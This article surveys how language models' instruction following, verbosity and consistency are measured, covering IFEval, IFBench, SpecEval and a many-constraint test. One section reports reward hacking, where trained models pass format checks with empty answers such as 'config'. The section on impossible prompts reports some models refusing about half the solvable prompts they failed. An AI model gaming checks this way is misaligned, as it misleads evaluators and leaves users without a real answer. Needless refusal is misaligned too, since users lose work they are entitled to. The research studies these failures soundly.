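# Measuring behavioral fidelity in language models: instruction following, verbosity and reasoning consistency

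## What behavioral fidelity means and how it is scored

Behavioral fidelity is the degree to which a language model follows its user's instructions, including those about format, leaves out unnecessary text, and reaches the same conclusion when the user rewords a problem. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Most public comparisons of these models measure their ability in mathematics, coding and factual recall rather than their fidelity, which matters even in ordinary tasks. A booking system that needs a date in the form 2026-12-05 fails if the model returns the right date inside a full sentence. A tenant who asks the same question about a lease in two wordings and gets opposite answers cannot rely on either.

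A prompt is the text that a model receives. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They write one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Temperature controls that choice. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps, sometimes using thousands of tokens, before it gives a final answer. A constraint is one checkable requirement on a response, such as "exactly three paragraphs". A test is saturated when it no longer separates the strongest models, usually because they all score near the maximum.

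### Other uses of the word

"Fidelity" has no settled meaning. In work on role-play it means keeping to a character. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) scores "persona fidelity" by a model's knowledge, its style and its consistency in character, and finds that all three decline as a dialogue goes on. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) applies the word to whole simulated populations and defines several kinds of fidelity. One compares how widely a trait varies among simulated and real people. Another measures whether the simulated people show the traits that the researchers specified. A third compares the kinds of answer, right and wrong, that simulated and real people give on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, so a simulation can lose this kind of fidelity by answering too well.

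For auditors of commercial services, fidelity means that a company selling access to a model actually serves that model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes resellers who may substitute a smaller model, or a "quantized" copy that stores its numbers at lower precision to save money, and still charge the full rate. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, because their outputs followed a different distribution. This is a separate subject, but it matters for every score in the field, because if a service runs something other than the model it names, the test results describe the substitute.

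### Capability and correctness

Fidelity is not the same as capability, since a model can know an answer and still return it in the wrong form. Fidelity also does not reliably increase with capability. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared how often two sizes of Llama 3.1 stayed faithful to a source text. On what the paper calls confirming sources, the rates were similar, at 97.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model. On opposing sources, the smaller model stayed faithful 89.9% of the time and the larger one 69.6%. The larger model's rate fell further, to 54.3%, when it reasoned step by step before answering. These results cover only one pair of older models, and faithfulness to a source is related to faithfulness to an instruction but not the same, but they are enough to show that fidelity cannot be inferred from a capability score.

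Consistency, the part of fidelity that concerns conclusions, is agreement between a model's answers to equivalent problems, whether or not the answers are right. Two problems are equivalent if they differ in wording or form but must have the same answer. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) states that its experiments "measure consistency, not correctness", and that a more stable model does not necessarily make better decisions.

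Accuracy and consistency constrain each other. If a model gives different answers to two equivalent problems, at least one answer is wrong, so a model with accuracy *a* on each version can disagree with itself on at most 2(1 − *a*) of the pairs. At 90% accuracy, disagreement can range from 0%, if the model makes the same mistakes in both versions, to 20%, if it never gets both versions of a problem wrong. Accuracy alone does not show where in that range a model falls.

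### Faithful to what?

A claim of fidelity needs a standard, and three are in use.

- **The user's explicit instruction.** The user asked for three paragraphs, and the response has three or it does not.
- **The developer's published specification.** Several companies publish documents on how their models should behave, from absolute prohibitions down to matters of tone.
- **The model's own answers to equivalent problems.** Here there is no outside text to compare with. One answer serves as the yardstick for the other.

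A user may ask for something that the specification forbids. For such cases, OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, has a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gave them.

Of the three, the specification is the one most users never see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document partly describes the company's models and partly sets a target for them, usually up to three months ahead of their current behavior. It says the models fall short because training can lag behind revisions of the text, can teach the wrong behavior by accident, and never covers every situation that arises in use. A model may also produce the right output in training for reasons that don't hold in other situations.

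Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, measured the shortfall from outside. They set a low bar on purpose: a model should at least satisfy its own developer's document when the developer's own model does the grading. They call this three-way consistency, because it compares the specification, the model's outputs and the verdicts of the judge. They split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write prompts to probe each one. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all. The model under test answered each prompt, and a judge model, given the statement with examples of good and bad responses, returned true or false. The score is the share of true verdicts:

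score = (1/*N*) Σ *J*(*s*, *x*, *y*)

where *s* is the statement, *x* the prompt, *y* the response, and *J* is 1 for a compliant response and 0 otherwise.

Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. Each company's models were tested against a different set of rules, so the scores don't rank the companies. Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were tested against 23 rules from a 2022 research paper on a dialogue agent called Sparrow. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both compliant and non-compliant responses, so a score of 0.816 doesn't mean that a model breaks its rules in 18% of ordinary conversations. The scores hardly changed when they averaged over judges from all three companies, which is little evidence that models judge themselves leniently.

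Specifications can also cover form and length. Under OpenAI's specification at the time, a refusal should typically be one sentence and never preachy. The Anthropic models in the study followed that specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did, but they did poorly on this statement because many of their refusals were long and could seem judgmental. GPT-4.1 kept its refusals short and passed.

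OpenAI has since built its own test suite. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents it as a measure of how well models follow the Model Spec. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that every developer with such a document should report how closely its models follow it.

### Why it matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and at least one large developer has made fidelity more central to how it describes that goal. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a Model Spec built around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of this approach". The other four values are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human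 agency, and care. The revision also removes most of the detailed style guidance, so a response that broke a style rule in an earlier edition may now be acceptable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

A user's intent covers more than their explicit instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new spec that warns against two opposite failures. A model "that follows instructions only literally" is least useful in cases its users did not foresee, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Tests of explicit constraints reveal little about either failure because they cover the easy cases, where the user has written down the intention and anyone can check the result.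 If a model fails to follow an instruction to write three paragraphs, there is some reason to doubt it on vaguer requests. Success is much weaker evidence that it will handle those requests well, since a model that follows instructions only literally would also pass.

### Three ways of scoring

A program check is code that decides, without human or model judgment, whether a response meets a constraint. It might count paragraphs, look for a forbidden word, or try to read the output as JSON, a common text format for data. IFEval, a widely used test of explicit rules, works this way. The method is fast, repeatable and cheap. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, estimates that exact matching costs about one cent per thousand responses, compared with a thousand dollars or more for human graders.

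Rule-based checks typically err by being too literal. A check for three paragraphs will pass three paragraphs of nonsense, and a string comparison will fail a good answer that uses different words from the reference. Commey gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital", which have the same content but would not match in a string comparison.

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the responses of other models. It can assess requirements that are hard to check with code, such as "be encouraging without giving false hope". Commey puts the correlation between judge models and human labels in earlier studies at roughly 0.70 to 0.85, with wide variation by task.

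Judges are prone to length bias, a tendency to prefer the longer of two equally good answers. They can also apply the wording of a rule and miss its purpose, as in one example from SpecEval. Under OpenAI's specification, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. Several models responded to an emergency with CPR instructions, and the judges marked them non-compliant, although CPR would have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues fault the judges for following the narrow wording too closely, and the statement for being badly specified. A low score in the three-way comparison therefore means that the document, output and verdict do not fit together, and someone still has to read the responses to find out which of them is at fault.

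**Comparison of paired answers.** This method gives a model two related prompts and compares the results. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general form for it. Let *R* be a relation between the two prompts, for instance "same question, different wording", and *S* the relation that should then hold between the two answers, for instance "same conclusion". The consistency function is

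φ = 1[*R* → *S*] − 1

The bracket is 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. Pres and colleagues show what the method adds using the example of sycophancy, the tendency to shift answers toward a user's stated opinion. Each answer may look sensible on its own, and the fault appears only when a researcher changes the stated opinion, keeps the question fixed, and sees the answer change.

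Consistency tests can often be run without knowing the right answer, so they are attractive where right answers are expensive or disputed. For the same reason, their main error is to reward stable mistakes. A model that replies "yes" to every question is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training for consistency and correctness together, to rule out such trivial solutions.

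A model may give different outputs when it receives the same prompt twice. Commey points out that this sampling noise can occur even at temperature zero, because of how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests. If a researcher reports that a model changed its answer in 8% of reworded pairs, the result shows little about rewording until someone repeats the original prompts and measures how often the answer changes anyway.

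A score describes a model together with a prompt, whichever method a researcher uses. Commey tested Qwen 2.5, a small open model, on answering from supplied documents with citations. Passes fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 when Commey appended generic rules to the user's prompt. That drop is too large to ignore, even though the 30 cases were variations on a smaller hand-written set and so count for less than 30 independent ones.

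### One prompt, two responses

This invented prompt tests reasoning, instruction following and verbosity together: "A parcel that does not go by van is not fragile. This parcel does not go by van. Is it fragile? Reply in lowercase letters only." The correct answer is no. The format rule is explicit, but there is no instruction to be brief. Still, one word is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, so anything more is excess length, meaning text beyond the shortest sufficient answer.

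Model A replies "no". Model B replies "No. A parcel that does not go by van is not fragile, and this parcel does not go by van, so it is not fragile."

The consistency test then gives each model the same problem with only the first sentence changed, to "Every fragile parcel goes by van". The new sentence is logically equivalent to the original, so the answer is still no. Model A now replies "cannot tell". Model B again concludes that the parcel is not fragile.

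| What is scored | Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase only (first prompt) | Program check for capital letters | Pass | Fail |
| Excess length (first prompt) | Words beyond the one-word answer | 0 | 24 |
| Correct conclusion (first prompt) | Comparison with the known answer | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency (both prompts) | Comparison of the two conclusions | No | Yes |

An accuracy test that used only the first prompt would score the two models equally. Model A does better on format and length, and Model B does better on consistency. A judge model asked to choose the better response to the first prompt might pick either one. Some judges would credit Model B's response for showing its reasoning, and some would credit it for being longer, without good reason.

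To produce a single number, each model could be given 1 or 0 for format, length and consistency. With equal weights, Model A scores 2/3 and Model B scores 1/3. Model B scores higher only if consistency carries more than half of the total weight. A third model that replied "yes" to both prompts would beat them both with full marks on all three dimensions, even though both its answers would be wrong. The scores don't determine what the weights should be. The choice of weights would matter little if models that do well on one dimension generally did well on the others, but Models A and B are invented, so they can't show whether this is true of real models.

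## IFEval and IFBench: checking explicit rules with a program

Google researchers introduced IFEval in November 2023 in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). To test instruction following without human graders or judge models, they included only instructions that code can check, such as "Write 450 to 500 words". They excluded "Write with a funny tone" because graders have no clear standard for it.

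*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes logic constraints, which concern words, format or structure, from semantic constraints, which concern things like topic and tone. IFEval and its successor, IFBench, contain only logic constraints, so neither directly measures whether a model can be tactful or stay on topic.

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Zhou and colleagues started from simple tasks, such as writing an essay, and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. Random constraints can conflict, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so the researchers used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They also had a model reword the prompts and then edited the results by hand, because a good score might otherwise reflect only familiarity with one phrasing.

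The checks are simple. For "no commas", a program searches the response for a comma, and the response fails if it contains one. For a paragraph count, the prompt tells the model to separate paragraphs with a divider of three asterisks, and the program can split the text at each divider and count the pieces. A response with the right number of paragraphs but only blank lines between them fails. For JSON, the program tries to parse the entire output as data, so a response with even one sentence before the data fails.

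Some constraints are very easy to meet. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample response in Zhou and colleagues' paper is about a dozen words long, so the limit made no difference.

### Four scores from the same responses

IFEval produces four scores, because there are two ways to count and two ways to check. Let *v*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to prompt *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not, let *m*ᵢ be the number of constraints in prompt *i*, and let *N* be the number of prompts. Then

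per-constraint pass rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ

all-constraints pass rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the response meets every constraint in the prompt, so a response that misses one constraint fails the whole prompt.

A strict check tests the response exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. If a user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain string comparison will fail because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. The loose check therefore tests eight versions of the response: the original, and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. A constraint counts as met if any version passes.

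Two invented responses show how far the scores can diverge. The first prompt is "Write a thank-you note for a scarf. Use no commas. End with the exact phrase 'Yours Ana'." The model writes "Sure, here it is:", "Thank you for the scarf." and "Yours Ana" on three separate lines. The ending is right, but the first line contains a comma, so the response meets one of the two constraints under the strict check and both under the loose one.

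The second prompt is "Recommend a book. Use only lowercase letters, include the word 'river' and write at least 20 words." The model writes "try the wind in the willows, a story about life on a river bank." The response has 14 words, so it meets two of the three constraints under either check.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint pass rate | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |
| All-constraints pass rate | 0/2 = 0% | 1/2 = 50% |

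The gaps are smaller on the real test, but they still matter. GPT-4 met 83.57% of constraints under the strict check and 85.37% under the loose one, and it met every constraint in 76.89% and 79.30% of prompts, respectively. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored between 43.07% and 59.11%, depending on which of the four measures was used. An "IFEval score" quoted without its settings could therefore be off by 16 points for the same responses. The gap between the per-constraint and all-constraints rates also grows with the number of constraints in a prompt. A model that met each constraint 84% of the time, independently, would pass only 59% of prompts with three constraints, and far fewer with dozens.

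The loose check can pass responses that should fail. A response that exceeds a word limit may pass once the program has deleted its first line. The program also checks each constraint separately against the eight versions, so a response can pass two constraints even if no single version meets both. Zhou and colleagues recommend the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

### Why near-perfect scores raised suspicion

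By 2025, the best models scored close to the maximum on IFEval. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 95.9%, but they also found that small changes to the prompts lowered scores. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, about the same as GPT-4 two years earlier.

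Small models had improved in general, so some of this was surely real. But IFEval's list of constraints is short and public, and each constraint comes with a working checker, so a developer can generate unlimited training examples without using the test prompts. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, an Nvidia model, describes creating training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. A model trained this way might learn to follow the 25 constraints on the list and still be poor at following others.

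Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on 29 constraints of their own and then added IFEval's constraints in batches of five. IFEval scores were highest when the training included all 25 of IFEval's constraints. The number added had much less effect on scores for unfamiliar constraints.

The other experiment changed only the numbers in the constraints. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range from the test consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

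### IFBench's unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and her colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built IFBench in response. It has 58 new constraints. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They then added the constraints to requests from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Human annotators checked that each request was compatible with its constraints. The final test has 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

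Many of the constraints are strange. One requires every word to have a prime number of letters, and another requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. The requests are real, but the constraints are added to them artificially. In the samples on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, one prompt asks for a proof about metric spaces with two statements for every question, and another asks about night-time air pollution and requires ten palindromes in the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that the constraints can seem contrived.

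GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. The low scores alone don't establish that, because the researchers also deliberately chose difficult constraints. Using only words of prime length is harder than avoiding commas, whether or not a model has been trained on either. Their experiments with added constraints and shifted ranges are better evidence, because they kept the test fixed and varied only the training.

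More elaborate rules are also harder to check. In one of the Stanford samples, the prompt asks for quotations nested at least three levels deep. The response never goes deeper than two, but the program marks it correct. It may have counted the apostrophe in "one's", inside a quotation, as another quotation mark.

### Training on program checks

A program that can grade responses can also supply the reward for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues applied this method to Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2, with 16 responses per prompt.

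| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards from program checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program checks plus a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The training transferred to IFBench. The largest gain was on rules about individual words, where the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1, while counting improved only from 45.3 to 53.1. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training on up to three, even though no prompt in IFEval or IFBench has more than three.

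The researchers call the test constraints "unseen", which slightly overstates how new they are. Both the training list and the test list include a rule to place a given keyword as the *m*-th word of the *n*-th sentence. The training list also asks for one palindrome, and the test list asks for ten. Some of the transfer is therefore to constraints very similar to those the model practiced. *VerIF* (2025) provides independent evidence of transfer. It trained on five broad types of constraint and found gains on most of IFEval's types, including some outside those five.

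The training also had a drawback, as the last column of the table shows: Tülu's score fell by more than a third on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare responses to general requests. Pyatkin and colleagues print one response that helps explain the drop. The prompt was a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, with instructions to use certain keywords, write at least 972 words and highlight at least six sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem.

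The researchers tried to correct this with a preference model, a separate program trained to predict which responses people like. A response that passed a check earned an extra point if the preference model rated it highly and lost half a point if not. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score. The researchers describe the resulting model as scoring slightly lower on instruction following, but it lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

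*VerIF* combined code checks with a judge model from the start. The full method scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code checks. Removing the judge instead lowered the score to 74.7%, even though IFEval is graded entirely by code. So the two kinds of feedback need not conflict.

### Is IFBench saturated?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, soon added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, a widely read ranking that combines several tests into one measure of general ability. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 294 prompts, five attempts at each, and scoring by the all-constraints pass rate under the loose check.

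On May 11, 2026, Ai2 (2026) published an article on why the company used the test. Most tests in the index saturate within about six months, it reported, but IFBench had not. These were some of the scores at the time:

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Leading Claude models | 54.3% to 58.6% |

The models' order on IFBench did not match their general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, just behind GPT-5.5 at 60, but they were about 20 points or more apart on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested in the article that this is because developers train heavily for coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following.

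Five weeks later, on June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", meaning that it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. The company gave no IFBench scores to support the decision.

Both statements can be right only if they refer to different things. In May, the test still had 17 points of headroom, and scores varied widely among leading models. With 294 prompts, the standard error of a score near 80% is roughly 2 percentage points, so a 20-point gap cannot be due to chance. But the test was already separating the very top models poorly, since Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 were less than one standard error apart. Between May and June, newer Claude models may also have closed the gap. Ai2's article did not include Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, which led the revised index.

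The newest scores support the June view, at least for the top of the table. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3, at its medium reasoning setting, first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. That lead is about one prompt in 294. All three models were available by mid-June, and the best score has risen by only 0.4 points since May, even though Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new releases. A top score on IFBench is a poor guide to general ability, since MiniMax-M3 had 44 points on the June index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.

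It is odd for scores to stall at 83%. Faulty checkers or badly matched prompts might make the last points unattainable, or developers may have lost interest once the test left the index. More worryingly, some of the highest scores may come from models that more readily give a worse answer to satisfy the rule.

### Passing the check without answering

Reward hacking occurs when training improves a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. Yoon, Seo and colleagues studied it on IFBench in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026). Co-author Hamish Ivison had also worked on IFBench itself.

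They scored each response on constraint satisfaction and quality. They measured constraint satisfaction with the usual all-constraints pass rate under the loose check. For quality, three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well the response answered the user's request, ignoring the added constraint.

In the clearest example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a request alone and wrote a substantial explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the researchers added a rule to include exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed because it contains five numbers, but the judges rated it 2.00. Among the frontier models in the study, those that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality responses. All of them answered well without a constraint, and the biggest drops in quality after adding one were among the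 models that passed most often.

The study measures average quality and does not count how many passing responses were empty, but the average drops for trained models are large. Yoon and colleagues trained five small model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with rewards from program checks alone. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts that a model had failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 even on prompts that it had passed both times. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, replied "config". Before training, it had given a proper explanation that also passed the check.

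The same pattern appears in downloadable models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models the researchers compared, the version with further reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but answered requests less well than the earlier version. That training also covered other tasks, so unlike the researchers' own experiments, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the program checks.

Some loss of quality is acceptable because the rules themselves require it. An explanation in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will be worse than an unrestricted one, and a judge that never sees the rule will rate it lower. Length bias may add to the apparent loss, because the trained models wrote much less. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Neither point excuses "config", but both mean that the fall in ratings probably overstates the damage.

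Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term in the reward. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the response. By Bayes' rule,

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The first term on the right depends on whether the response meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone, and the usual reward leaves it out. "Config" scores high on the first term and very low on the second.

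Adding the second term to the reward did not fix the problem. Models learned to produce repetitive text, which scores as likely because it is very predictable. In the smallest model, the average response grew to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with program checks alone.

Their correction, CALIF, rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The researchers then measure each answer's per-token likelihood given the request alone, and these two values set the lower and upper ends of the range. During training, a response that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood is within the range. If its likelihood is below the range, it gets only the ordinary reward. If its likelihood is above the range, it gets no reward, which removes the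 incentive to repeat.

| Average over five configurations | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Program checks alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept response quality at its starting level but gave up more than half the gain in constraint satisfaction. It still worked better than the standard remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model. For the smallest model, a penalty large enough to restore quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above its starting point of 22.22%, while CALIF reached 28.78%. On three other instruction-following tests, which use judge models and cover requirements that code cannot check, CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on program checks alone did so in 14. These results come from small models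 with middling response quality, and it is unknown whether CALIF would work as well on a frontier model.

CALIF also changes only the training, so "config" still passes on IFBench. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, instead changes the scoring, using a version of IFEval that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. The flower-shop response would fail under that rule, but a one-word answer might still pass.

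## The Constraint Saturation Evaluation: many rules in one request

Prompts in IFEval and IFBench contain at most three constraints, but many real requests contain more. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test built from the instructions of working AI agents, which average 11.9 constraints each. The Constraint Saturation Evaluation measures how well models follow constraints as the number grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints and ran 369,753 program checks on the responses.

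Judge models are especially unreliable for this purpose. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, graded the same responses to ten-constraint prompts with a program and with GPT-4o as judge. The program found that 21.3% of the responses met every constraint, while GPT-4o found that 65.7% did.

### How the prompts are made

The test has 36 types of constraint. Some just ban a word, while others require an exact number of sentences, progressively longer sentences, or the solution to a small logic puzzle. One sample prompt with four constraints asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

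To make a prompt with *k* constraints, a program draws *k* types at random, fills in details such as a target of 40 to 60 words, and shuffles their order. If a filter then finds a contradiction, the program discards the combination and draws again.

The filter always blocks some pairs, such as a ban on digits and a requirement for numbers with a given sum. Other pairs conflict only for certain values. Six sentences of at least ten words each need at least 60 words, so they can't fit in a response of exactly 50 words. An acrostic on "DREAM" needs five sentences, so it conflicts with a limit of three.

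The filter rejects about 32% of four-constraint combinations and 98% of twelve-constraint combinations, so the longest prompts contain only constraints that combine easily. Vasileva checked whether the filter also made the individual constraints in long prompts easier or harder, and found no significant difference when they were tested alone.

Vasileva wrote 57 impossible prompts on purpose, but she counted 444 among the 4,527 in the test, so some apparently got in by accident. She excluded all 444 from the main results. Any impossible prompts she missed would lower scores on long prompts for a reason unrelated to the models.

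### Pass rates and half-life

The test uses IFEval's two pass rates, calculated separately for each number of constraints. Let *P*(*k*) be the per-constraint rate and *A*(*k*) the all-constraints rate on prompts with *k* constraints. Then

half-life = the smallest *k* for which *A*(*k*) < 50%

The name "half-life" is a little misleading, because the metric is the number of constraints at which success falls below 50%, not the number at which it falls to half its starting value. A model with a half-life of 7 passes at least half of the prompts with six constraints. A model that fails most prompts with a single constraint has a half-life of 1.

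Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint rate falls gradually:

*P*(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1)

Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-constraints rate falls much faster, from 70.7% at one constraint to 5.7% at eight and 1.4% at twelve. At eight constraints, the models met about 41% of the individual constraints.

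| Model | All-constraints rate, all prompts | Per-constraint rate, all prompts | Per-constraint rate, *k* = 1 | Per-constraint rate, *k* = 8 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% | 67.0% | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.6% | 55.6% | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
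| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 15.5% | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models have a half-life of 3 or less. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but that describes only the top two models, and 50% is a low threshold for "reliable". Newer models may well do better.

The half-life also depends on the constraints in the pool. Many are hard even alone, and easier ones would give longer half-lives. *IFScale*, for example, asks for a business report that includes up to 500 given words. In a reanalysis of its data, *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 24 model configurations, all older than GPT-5.5, still included between 7% and 69% of the words when given 500.

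### Which constraints fail first

Structural and ordering constraints, such as exact counts and sentences of increasing length, lose about twice as much of their starting pass rate per added constraint as lexical ones, such as required or banned words. Vasileva's explanation is that a model only has to include a required word once, but it has to keep track of a sentence count until the end and can get it wrong with each sentence it adds.

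To test this, she also gave each response a partial score. A response with 48 words when the target is 50 fails the check but scores about 0.96. Where partial scores are much higher than pass rates, models seem to understand the constraint but fail to meet it. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 78.6% and the pass rate was 28.4%. For the rule requiring a scene to be described in JSON, the two scores were almost equal. Constraints with a larger gap tended to decay faster, with a correlation of −0.584 between the gap and the slope.

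This only partly supports the explanation. A letter ban also has to hold until the last word and has one of the largest gaps, yet it kept 95% of its starting pass rate at eight or more constraints. Vasileva found that 70.6% of genuine violations came in the first fifth of the response, so models tended to break the ban early or not at all. The gap also depends on how partial credit works, because a text with one forbidden letter in 300 gets nearly full marks, whatever the reason for the slip.

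The ranking of constraint types is not very stable either. An earlier version of the study, which Vasileva presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covered 30 constraint types and 14 models. In that version, relational constraints such as ordering puzzles decayed fastest, at 2.4 times the rate of lexical ones. The average curve also leveled off at about 16%, while the average curve in the larger study had no such floor.

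### What models do with impossible prompts

Vasileva made some prompts impossible on purpose, for example by telling a model to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". As expected, no response passed every check, but these prompts show which constraint a model gives up. Models almost always included the required word and broke the ban on the letter. When a prompt both banned digits and required them, models usually left them out.

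These patterns held across all 15 models, but some rest on only three prompts. They also don't show whether the model points out the contradiction, which matters most to a user. Models differ greatly in how readily they refuse. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the *solvable* prompts that they failed, GPT-5.5 refused 17%, and the Llama models refused under 1%. The test counts both refusals and silent violations as failures, though a user would at least know about a refusal.

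### Do failures multiply?

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet ten constraints at once only 0.95^10 ≈ 60% of the time. This happens even if no constraint interferes with another. Vasileva argues that this arithmetic explains the collapse.

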